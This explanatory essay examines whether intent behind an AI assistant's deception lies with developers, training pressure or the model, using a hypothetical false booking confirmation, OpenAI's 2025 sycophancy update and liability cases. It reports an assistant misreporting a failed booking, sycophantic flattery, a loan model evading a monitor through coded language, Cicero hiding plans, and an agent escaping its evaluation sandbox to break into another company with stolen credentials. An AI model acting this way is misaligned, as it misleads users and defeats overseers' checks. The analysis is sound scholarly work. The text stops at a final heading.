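# Where the Intent Lies When an AI System Deceives: Developers, Training or the Model

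## What it means to ask who intended a deception

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a document or a conversation. Assistants sometimes give people false information, and some of these falsehoods look more like lies than mistakes because the system already contained the correct information and the false version served someone's interests. Philosophers and lawyers mostly reserve the word "deception" for false beliefs that someone causes on purpose. When an assistant misleads someone, it is unclear whether the intent lies with the people who built or deployed the system, the training that shaped its replies, or the model itself.

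A user asks a travel website's assistant to book a flight to Lisbon. The booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see, and the assistant replies, "Your flight is booked." Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models in a simulated version of this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. We can imagine three quite different histories behind the assistant's reply.

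In the instruction case, the company behind the website has told the assistant never to mention a failed booking, because the service desk can sort it out in the morning. In the ratings case, nobody has given that instruction. The model was trained on user ratings, and users who read "booked" gave higher ratings than users who read "error", so training made the false confirmation more likely. In the aim case, there is no instruction either, but something inside the network works as a goal of keeping the user from leaving for another site. The assistant confirms the booking because a user who believes it went through will stay.

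Alternatively, the model may misread the error code, in which case the user ends up with a false belief although nobody has deceived them.

The user sees the same four words in each case, but the remedies differ. The company can delete an instruction, and the developer can change what the ratings reward. If the assistant itself aims to keep users on the site, blocking one false sentence may only lead it to another.

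### How a language model is made and used

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and filter text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, the weights, to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, these are wrong guesses about the next piece of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in the same style. Human text includes sales patter, excuses and lies. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list imitation of such text as one way a system can pick up manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted. A base model might write "Your flight is booked" only because confirmations tend to follow booking requests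 in the text it learned from.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes how a developer trains a base model further. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. When they come from people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

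People shape each of these steps by picking the examples, the signals and the weight each signal carries. Training pressure, the tendency of training to strengthen whatever scores well, begins once outputs are scored. Suppose eight in ten users give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation and only two in ten to an honest error message, because they cannot see what the tool returned. Each round of updates then pushes the model further toward the false confirmation, though no memo or line of code mentions failed bookings. Carroll and colleagues would say the false confirmation has an incentive, meaning it raises the reward the system receives in training. They add that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it trained too briefly to find the rewarded behaviour. OpenAI's update is an example of this pressure in a real product. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down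 data as an extra reward signal, and it believes this probably helped make the model flatter and placate users in ways the company had not intended.

A represented goal, meaning an outcome encoded inside the model that guides its choice of action, is harder to locate. Training can produce such a goal but need not, because a user's rating depends on the reply and not on how the network arrived at it. One network might use a shortcut and send a confirmation after any booking request. Another might predict what the user will believe and pick the reply that keeps the user on the site. Both would earn the same thumbs-up, and the training update would strengthen both. Knowing exactly what the developer rewarded is therefore not enough to tell which network training produced.

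The developer is the organisation that chose the training data, objectives and default behaviour. The deployer, often a different company, then builds the model into a product, connects tools such as the booking software and writes a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own message, the user prompt, and that the user normally does not see. Rewriting a system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly. OpenAI's staff rewrote theirs late on a Sunday night to reduce much of the harm from the faulty update, while the return to the older model took about another day. The instruction in the booking case would probably be in the system prompt, so the travel company could intend the deception without the developer knowing about it.

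### Intent, means and side effects

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1963), defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, as quoted in Frey (2023), the answer "gives a reason for acting". A man who knocked a cup off the table because something startled him can explain what happened, but he had no aim in doing it.

Suppose a human clerk, instead of the assistant, had said that the flight was booked. He said it so that the customer would believe it, he wanted her to believe it so that she would not go to a competitor, and he wanted to keep her because he earns a commission. Thompson (1998) points out in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that asking "why?" repeatedly in this way traces an agent's reasoning backwards. The clerk started from the commission and reasoned his way to what he said. The commission is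 his end, the customer's false belief is a means to it, and he intends both.

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and this affects what it takes to attribute one to a machine. Kieran Setiya explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) that most now treat it as a mental state that lies behind the action. Anscombe's followers instead find the intention in the structure of the action itself. On the majority view, someone who attributes an intention to a model must describe some state inside it. On Anscombe's view, observers can learn more from behavior alone, and Frey stresses that people can usually see one another's intentions in what they do and ask only when in doubt. A further question is whether an assistant's answer to "Why did you say that?" deserves the same trust as a human clerk's.

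An agent can foresee an outcome without intending it. The standard illustration, which Alison McIntyre discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, so he needs the deaths. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that nearby civilians will die, but his plan would work just as well if they had all left town.

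The comparison between a developer that trains on user ratings and the tactical bomber is weaker than it may seem. Like the bomber, the developer wants one thing, satisfied customers, and foresees another, a few false confirmations. But if its managers know that ratings rise because users believe in bookings that do not exist, their plan depends on that false belief, which begins to look like a means. McIntyre calls the general difficulty the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to an agent's chosen means that no agreed rule separates what the agent intends from what it merely foresees.

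Calling a harm a side effect does not excuse it. Setiya, adapting an example of Anscombe's, imagines a man who goes on pumping water into a house after he learns that the water is poisoned. Setiya holds that the man poisons the people inside intentionally, even though he does not want to harm them. People are also more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result, according to a finding by Joshua Knobe that McIntyre reports. Public claims that an AI company "intentionally" deceived its users may therefore partly express disapproval of the company.

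The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, gives lawyers a finer set of terms. It has four degrees of culpability, ordered from most to least blameworthy, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The right-hand column applies them to a developer that trained on user ratings.

| Degree | What it requires when the law concerns a result | The developer in the ratings case |
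|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Managers want users to believe in bookings that do not exist |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Tests show the model confirming failed bookings, and managers release it unchanged |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An engineer warns that the ratings may reward false confirmations, and managers press on |
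| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Nobody thinks of checking, though any careful developer would have |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person. Under the Code, "with intent" means "purposely", so only the top row counts as intent in the strict sense. The word "person" can include a corporation.

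### Whose intent makes it deception

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with the dictionary definition that to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. This is too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver, and so would a woman who mentions a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks of C. S. Lewis. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" for the wider class, which includes accidents. "Deceive" also implies success, so if the user checks with the airline before believing the assistant's false claim, the assistant has only attempted to deceive.

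The traditional definition is easy to apply when the same person intends the deception and does the speaking, but an assistant can separate the two. One refinement that Mahon sets out requires the deceiver to bring about evidence *in order to* cause the false belief. On this view, Andrew does not deceive Ben by getting him to read somebody else's book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England, but he does if he writes the book himself to make Ben believe it. The travel company that orders its assistant to hide failures resembles Andrew as the writer, with the assistant in the place of the book. The developer that trained on ratings also produced the model that produced the evidence, but not in order to make anyone believe that a booking had been made. On the refined definition, then, the ratings case has no deceiver unless the model is one.

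Two definitions that depart from the tradition change that verdict. Thomas Carson's keeps the intent to cause the belief, but requires only that the deceiver not believe it true, not that he think it false. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and persuades a friend that it is, deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A company that has its assistant confirm every booking without checking is in much the same position. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drop intent altogether, so by their definition even the model that misread the error code deceives the user, whatever anyone intended. This is a minority view, and its drawback is that it uses the same word for honest error and fraud.

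Heather Roff's 2020 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *AI Deception*, considers whether deception requires intent. If it does, and intent requires a theory of mind (an understanding of what others believe and want), then the AI systems of that time could deceive only as tools of a human who intended the deception. If it does not, an agent can learn to deceive without understanding what deception is.

Definitions of manipulation also differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues cite one by Daniel Susser that requires intent, one by Marcia Baron that requires only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it, and one for language agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that leaves intent out. A company could therefore accept that its system manipulates people under one definition and deny it under another without disputing any facts.

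### Levels of deception

Animals often mislead one another, with very different amounts of thought behind it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapt Robert Mitchell's scale of animal deception to AI in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

Passive deception is the lowest level. A stick insect's body fools predators, and the insect cannot stop this. Conditioned deception, the next level, responds to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it has no need to go out, misleading its owner. Mitchell separated inborn responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge them because the distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The highest level is strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in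 another entity to accomplish some outcome. A poker player who bluffs bets because of what he expects his opponent to think, and he would bet differently if he read the opponent differently.

To tell the dog from the poker player, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of conditioning. A user could test the booking assistant in a similar way by writing that the airline has no reservation in her name. An assistant that repeats its confirmation word for word looks like the dog, while one that explains that airline records take an hour to update seems to be responding to her doubt. Training could have taught it that reply as well, though, so a single exchange would prove little.

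Smith and colleagues give a harder example, a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might have learned a reflex that links some nationalities to harsher words. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question.

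The level of deception in a model does not establish whether the people around it intended to deceive. Soldiers who hang a camouflage net intend to deceive, even though the net has no intentions.

### Three rival claims

About any real assistant that misleads its users, then, people can make three different claims.

- The developer or deployer intends the deception. Somebody at the company wants users to hold the false belief, as an end or as a means, and the model is the instrument.
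- Training produces the deception and nobody intends it. Misleading replies scored well, so training strengthened them, and any talk of the system's "intent" is shorthand for that history.
- The model intends the deception. It encodes some outcome, and it produces the false belief because the belief serves that outcome.

Some researchers object to the third claim in principle as well as on the evidence. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that misleading output is not a sign of deceitful intent, because language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. Carroll and colleagues set a lower bar, counting a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about its inner life or moral status. The answer therefore depends largely on when it is legitimate to describe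 a machine as having aims. This issue also underlies what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

More than one of the claims can be true of a particular falsehood, even though they are rival explanations of it. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) includes the example of designers who secretly instruct a model to lie to its users to make the designers more money. The designers plainly intend the deception, but the model may still plan which lie will work on which user. Training pressure can also produce a represented goal, if a network that pursues the outcome scores better than one with a crude shortcut. And the people's state of mind can change while the model stays the same. A developer that discovers the false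 confirmations in its logs in March and leaves the model in service until June may have been no worse than negligent in February, but by April it knows about them.

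## Intent in the developers' design choices

The simplest way to settle whose intent lies behind an assistant's falsehood is to say that the assistant has no intent of its own. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* that an AI system cannot lie because it has no intentions. He defines lying as saying something untrue on purpose so that someone will believe it. If a developer tells a model to keep certain information secret, the model's answers may leave that information out, but Hendler holds that the developer is the one hiding it.

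This view allows a machine what philosophers call derived intentionality, the aims or meanings that a thing has only because someone else gave them to it. A shopping list, for example, means "buy milk" only because its writer meant that. Hendler adds that a system could get desires or intentions only if people gave them to it. This may mean that the aims always remain ours, as with the list, or that people could succeed in giving a machine aims of its own.

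### Hilbert's chain of human intent

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Martin Hilbert (2026) bases an argument about legal responsibility on the view that only people have intentions. Hilbert teaches communication at the University of California, Davis, and discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. The article appeared in October 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

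Hilbert begins by claiming that a human chooses the objective of every machine-learning system before the learning starts. The person supplies data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe for producing a result, which a person would supply in ordinary programming. The goal is a reward to increase or a loss to reduce.

Hilbert goes through the varieties of machine learning to show that developers choose the objective in each. DeepMind's engineers chose the reward for their Atari-playing program, even though the program found the trick of boring a tunnel without their help. The developers of a language model chose to have it predict the next piece of text as a stand-in for learning language. In unsupervised learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher still decides what the system should try to reconstruct. Hilbert compares such a system to an employee who is still following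 orders when the boss sets targets and leaves the method open.

He then adds the deliberate choices people make after setting the objective and sorts all of them into five layers. The right-hand column applies his scheme to the booking assistant.

| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | The booking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Objective | Investors and the AI developer | What the system optimises | The developer decides to reward replies that users rate highly |
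| 1: Training and alignment | The AI developer | Data, architecture and fine-tuning | The developer picks the practice conversations, in which users cannot see tool errors |
| 2: Deployment | The deployer | Audience, system prompt and safeguards | The travel company connects the booking tool and writes the standing instructions |
| 3: Use | The user | Prompts and instructions | The user asks for a flight to Lisbon |
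| 4: Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The company follows up complaints about missing bookings, or ignores them |

Hilbert concludes from this that an unbroken chain of human intent connects a system's objective to its output. He treats an output as a composite of many people's intents, and attributes unexpected behaviour to human choices interacting with a training environment. Developers sometimes let one model generate the reward signal for another, which Hilbert says lengthens the chain without breaking it, since people also set up the supervising model. The chain weakens with distance, but he holds that only a system that could replace its own objective with goals untraceable to any human input would break it, and that no such system exists.

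He also distinguishes goals from intentions. In his usage, a goal is what the formula encodes, and an intention is a person's act of choosing that goal and standing behind it, so a model can have goals but not intentions.

### Grading intent with dice

If every output traces back to human choices, that alone cannot distinguish a fraud from an accident. Hilbert therefore grades each person's intent by how specific it was about the output that followed, using dice as an example. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, so he acts with purpose toward that result. A manufacturer who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If a roll does harm, he intended the die but was at most reckless or negligent about the harm, depending on how foreseeable it was.

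Hilbert supposes that harm follows only when a die lands on the same number five times in a row, and he puts the chance at 0.01 percent. That figure is right for five sixes, but the chance of five in a row of any number is about 0.08 percent. He says that if the manufacturer clearly warns buyers about such streaks, responsibility may shift to the person who keeps rolling. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and the developer shaped its odds by choosing the data, architecture and fine-tuning. The developer chose the process that made the words "Your flight is booked" likely, even though nobody there picked those words for this user.

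In the instruction case, the travel company made a one-sided die. The ratings case is more like a loaded die, except that a die maker can work out the odds from the die's shape, while a developer that rewards user ratings does not know how often the model will confirm a failed booking until somebody tests it. The developer's culpability therefore depends heavily on what it did to find out.

A developer can also know that its system will mislead people even when the risk to each person is small. Suppose tests show that the assistant falsely confirms one failed booking in 10,000, and it handles a million failed bookings a year. Any one customer will probably hear the truth, but the developer can expect about 100 false confirmations a year, and the chance of none is effectively zero. By the *Model Penal Code*'s standard, this developer knows that some customers will end up with false beliefs,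 though not which ones. Whether it acted knowingly or at most recklessly therefore depends on whether the result is described as misleading some customer or misleading a particular one.

Hilbert makes a similar calculation for a different harm. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 630,000 out of 900 million people.

### Choosing a goal and choosing the means

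Hilbert's account of how people build these systems is hard to dispute, but it shows only that people intended the process that produced the falsehood, not that any of them intended to deceive. If a sales manager demands fifty contracts a month and a salesman invents a discount to reach that target, the target helps to explain the lie and may have made it likely. But the manager intended only the contracts, unless he knew about the invented discount and was counting on it.

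One of Hilbert's own examples has this gap between setting a goal and intending how the system pursues it. In July 2026, operators switched off an OpenAI model's safety classifiers for a security evaluation, to measure its raw ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company's systems. The recovered record covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agent was trying to get a higher score in the evaluation, a goal that people had given it. Hilbert argues that when unexpected behaviour serves a goal that a human set, the human bears more responsibility for setting it. He may be right, but the operators could have chosen the goal without intending the break-in.

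To connect the goal with the means, Hilbert quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend you do not intend the means you take to your chosen end. Her remark concerns means that a person chooses, as the clerk chose to lie. A developer that rewards high ratings leaves it to training to determine how the system earns them, and its managers might first learn of the false confirmations from a newspaper. Her principle applies to the managers only if they find out and carry on because it is profitable.

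Even if the chain never breaks, an AI system could still have intentions of its own. Hilbert would count the chain as broken only if the system's goals did not derive in any way from earlier human input. Few people would break it by that standard, since they get their language and most of their values from others, yet people have intentions of their own.

Hilbert compares developing an AI system to bringing up children. He likens the objective to parents' basic choices about language and values, training to schooling, and deployment to the rules of a particular school or club. He quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who compares a programmer to a parent and thinks the system's speech at some point stops being the programmer's. Hilbert answers that traces of the programmer's intent are enough to keep some liability in place. A parent who lends a car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons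 is liable for what happens, even though the parent cannot fully control the driving from the passenger seat.

The parent's liability doesn't mean that the 15-year-old has no intentions. The parent has to answer for the child partly because the child makes decisions that the parent cannot control. The comparison is therefore a good reason to make developers pay for the harm their models do, but not a reason to accept Hendler's claim that a model cannot intend anything.

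Hilbert can reply that he never needed that claim. He accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output, but he holds them liable if their deliberate decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk of the business they chose to run. Joshua Krook makes a similar argument about Meta in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025). Before Meta launched chatbots with celebrities' faces in 2023, it had spent thousands of hours testing risky prompts, and other companies' chatbots had already failed in public. Krook infers that the problems were foreseeable.

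This reply works as an argument for liability, but much depends on how broadly a court defines the type of falsehood that must be foreseeable. Every developer can foresee that a language model will make some false statements, so a definition that broad would make developers liable for every error. A developer would foresee false booking confirmations only if it had considered the effect of ratings from users who cannot see tool errors. Making this reply also means giving up the claim that the deception was intended. Failing to prevent a foreseeable risk is recklessness or negligence, so a company can owe damages for a falsehood that nobody there wanted.

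### An intent that no employee holds

A developer may have thousands of employees, though it is convenient to speak of it as if it had one mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent with attitudes of its own. In their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and acts on both together. A company with settled ways of forming and revising its positions can do all of this.

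They support the argument with a puzzle about voting, which the booking assistant can illustrate. Suppose three managers discover the false confirmations. Company policy is to leave them in place only if customers who believe they have a booking stay with the site, the service desk can repair most failed bookings by morning, and keeping customers matters more than telling them the truth at once. Anna doubts the first condition, Ben the second and Carla the third, so each condition passes by two votes to one. But all three managers would vote against leaving the false confirmations in place, because each thinks one of the conditions fails.

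If the managers vote on the three claims and the company follows the results, it adopts a policy they all oppose. Voting directly on the policy leads the company to reject it unanimously while endorsing every reason for it. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to stay consistent must sometimes take positions its members do not hold. In the first version, the company plans to keep customers through their false belief. Since that belief is a means to keeping them, the company intends it by List and Pettit's account.

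A sceptic can answer that Anna, Ben and Carla know how the votes combine, and that the only real intentions here are theirs, including their intention to follow the procedure. The puzzle may also be rare in practice. More often, one engineer knows that ratings favour agreeable replies, another knows that users cannot see tool errors, and a third approves the release without hearing from either. Such scattered knowledge supports the charge that the company should have known, but it is weak evidence of corporate intent because it does not amount to a plan.

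List and Pettit's account also poses a problem for the view that only people intend. Their test for agency requires neither a brain nor consciousness, and their first example is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. Someone who uses the test to credit a company with intent cannot then deny that a language model has intent merely because it is not a person. Hendler's position is easier to defend if statements about what a company intends are always shorthand for what particular people in it intend.

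### Design-level intent

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose a scale for grading how dangerous a piece of deception research is. The scale requires a definition of deception that applies to algorithms, so they assess intent at the design level. They count an outcome as intentional if the algorithm has the structure it has *because* that structure causes the outcome.

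Starace and Soule built a system that clearly meets this test, a character that advises the player in a text-based role-playing game. One component infers what the player wants, a second inverts that profile, and a third writes advice that sounds helpful but serves the inverted goal. The second component exists to mislead the player. In trials with simulated players, 95.8 percent of the successful deceptions used true statements with misleading framing. A program that searched the character's replies for falsehoods would therefore miss nearly all of these deceptions, but an engineer could see the deception by reading the design.

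Starace and colleagues argue that the developer defines what an algorithm operates on, so a developer whose algorithm promotes a claim without encoding it as true has made an explicit design choice. In their view, ignorance does not excuse the developer, and failing to understand the system makes matters worse. This argument suits software written line by line, but it suits a trained network badly, because nobody wrote down which claims the network should treat as true. Starace and colleagues themselves survey experiments in which models deceived although, by their account, no researcher had made deception an objective and no reward encouraged it.

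Starace and colleagues find Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, harder to classify. Meta trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of game records and wanted it to be largely honest. But when Cicero planned to attack a player, a filter rejected draft messages that would have revealed the plan, so the remaining messages sounded cooperative. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, and no in-game message suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine. Starace and colleagues say that deception was not the design goal but still class Cicero as deceptive because of what it led players to accept.

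Their design-level test and their verdict on Cicero support different conclusions. One way to reconcile them is to apply the test only to the filter. Meta built it to remove revealing messages, presumably because a player who reveals an attack tends to lose. On that description, Meta designed in concealment as a means, though not lying. If the filter is instead described as a search for strong moves, it hides plans only as a side effect. Whether the design shows intent therefore depends on how one describes the designer's means, which is the same problem of closeness that arises in the bomber examples.

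### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI itself. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as overly supportive but disingenuous. Someone who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant may well believe it, so this kind of flattery can be deception if somebody intends them to believe it.

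The evidence that OpenAI intended its models to be sycophantic is weak. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A company can publish a rule and reward the opposite, so a rule is stronger evidence of intent when training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's record of enforcement is mixed. It says its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the April changes weakened it, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It also withdrew the update within days, although users who tried it before launch had liked it. Later user feedback contributed to that decision, so either commercial caution or principle could explain the withdrawal.

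OpenAI did have a motive. Krook argues that firms profit from keeping users engaged and so have a strong incentive to build chatbots that create a false rapport. A motive makes intent more plausible but does not prove it, and neither does the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added. People press thumbs-up for correct answers as well as flattering ones, and the company saw a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong. Its plan to please users would have worked just as well on users who disliked flattery. In this respect OpenAI is closer to the tactical bomber than the travel company is, because the travel company's ratings for a false confirmation depend on the user believing it.

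The facts also do not show that OpenAI had knowledge at launch, in the sense of being aware that a result was practically certain. The company's own test sets gave good results, and so did an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but that falls far short of such awareness. OpenAI did know by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete.

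The case for recklessness is stronger. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The decision-makers considered whether to hold the model back solely because of the testers' misgivings, and launched it because users had responded well. They consciously went ahead despite a warning, but it is less clear what they believed the warning was about. The testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. To prove recklessness, an investigator would want evidence that somebody had made the connection, perhaps an email suggesting that the odd tone was the sycophancy staff had been worrying about.

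Negligence fits best, because OpenAI already had research projects on emotional reliance and related problems but had not turned them into tests that a new model must pass. It tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch. OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Whether the lapse was gross enough to count as negligence under the *Model Penal Code* depends partly on what other developers were doing in April 2025, which OpenAI's account does not cover. The number of people exposed counts against the company, since 500 million were using ChatGPT each week.

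OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results are good. If the same thing happened again, OpenAI could no longer say it had overlooked the problem, and it would be much easier to argue that the company had been reckless.

### Evidence of a company's state of mind

Investigators can find evidence of a developer's or deployer's intent in what its employees wrote. The clearest evidence is a system prompt with an instruction to deceive users, for example by concealing failed bookings, though this is usually evidence only against the deployer.

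Reward design takes more interpretation, and it is most useful to ask whether the scorer could detect the falsehood. If the program that scores replies receives the booking tool's error message and still gives full marks for "Your flight is booked", whoever wrote that program rewarded the falsehood itself. If the scores come from users who never saw the error, the developer was rewarding pleasant replies and rewarded the falsehood only as a side effect. The two rewards might train almost identical assistants, but only the first is good evidence of the developer's purpose or knowledge.

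Written specifications, test results, internal warnings and minutes of launch meetings help establish who knew what, and when. Missing documents are harder to interpret. A developer that never tested its model will have no alarming results on file, so it may look more innocent than a competitor that tested carefully and launched anyway. Starace and colleagues refuse to accept ignorance as an excuse, which would remove that advantage.

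A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, saying that she had become addicted to both services as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent. The lawsuit concerned features such as autoplay and did not involve a chatbot or a lie, but it is relevant here because the jurors had to decide what the companies knew about the dangers of their own designs and how they had responded.

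Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked jurors whether the company knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design or operation was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, and they answered yes. The legal news service MLex reported the same finding about Meta. The question covers both knowledge and negligence, so the answer does not show which one the jurors found.

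On a further *Verdict Form*, the jurors had to decide whether each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The plaintiff had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases, and the jurors again answered yes for both companies. Malice has a wider legal meaning than evil intent. *California Civil Code section 3294* defines it as either conduct intended to injure the plaintiff or despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety. According to a note in CACI, the state's standard civil jury instructions, conscious disregard without an intent to injure is enough only if the conduct was also despicable.

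The verdict form combined malice, oppression and fraud in a single question, so the verdict does not establish that either company wanted to hurt children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's later ruling points to something closer to recklessness. The plaintiff's law firm, Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes the ruling in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram in conscious disregard of the rights and safety of its minor users, and substantial evidence suggesting that YouTube had put profit ahead of minors' safety.

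The same ruling supports Hilbert's distinction between designing a die and choosing a roll. The companies had argued that Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, shielded them from the claims. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl rejected this because the law does not address the companies' design choices. She had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, so the jurors could assess those choices without deciding who was responsible for any particular post.

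The verdict is not final. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, and Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June 2026. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), both companies filed notices of appeal in July but had not submitted their arguments by the middle of the month. Meta says it expects to win.

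The accusation in New Mexico's separate lawsuit against Meta was closer to deception. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the state used internal messages and documents to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. The jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms.

California's rule on punitive damages also requires more than List and Pettit do. Under section 3294, a corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the malicious act, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. If Anna, Ben and Carla were junior staff and nobody above them knew about their vote, their company could have a policy of deceiving its customers and still owe no punitive damages.

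## Deception produced by training pressure

Anna, Ben and Carla knew that their assistant was confirming failed bookings, but in the ratings case nobody at the company knows at first. The false confirmations there occur because earlier users believed them and rated them highly, so they are not random errors. Biologists know of many animals and plants that mislead others for a similar reason, without planning to.

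### Fireflies, hearts and functions

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that *Photinus* females use to attract mates, and they eat the *Photinus* males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that these females clearly deceive the males, although they surely have no intentions or beliefs about the matter. Definitions of deception that require an intention therefore exclude the firefly, but simply dropping the requirement, as Chisholm and Feehan do, leaves no way to distinguish deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte replace the deceiver's intention with the *function* of the deceptive trait.

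Philosophers can define a function without referring to a designer. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan later tied function to ancestry, so that a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that led to more copies. On her account, a malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because of what earlier hearts did. Philosophers call these selected-effect accounts. The firefly's false flash exists because similar flashes brought males within reach of her ancestors, so its function is to lure males. Functional deception is misleading behaviour that exists because misleading others got it selected, and the deceiver does not need to plan it.

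Artiga and Paternotte give a more exact definition in a later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (2023). They define a deceptive trait as a partial copy of something else, whose function is to put the observer in the state of mind that the original would produce, but with false content. A stick insect looks much like a branch to a predator, so the predator represents a branch where there is an insect. Resemblance alone is not enough. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, but both taste unpleasant, so a bird that learns to avoid both is right about each.

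The assistant's false confirmation fits this definition closely. It copies the wording of the original, a true confirmation of the kind that clerks and booking sites send, and leaves the user equally sure that she has a seat to Lisbon. If training strengthened the false confirmation because of that effect, misleading users is its function. The assistant that misread the error code produces the same sentence, but that kind of training history doesn't explain it. It also doesn't explain why a base model confirms a booking, which it does because confirmations usually follow requests. Pretraining strengthened that sentence because it matched human text, not because it misled readers.

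Calling a behaviour functional deception explains why it exists but not how it works. The assistant could be responding to a cue, like the dog that whines at the door, or planning, like the poker player. Training also resembles the dog's learning more than the firefly's evolution, because it adjusts a single network after each batch of scored replies, whereas natural selection sorts many organisms over generations.

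### Benefit and misinformation

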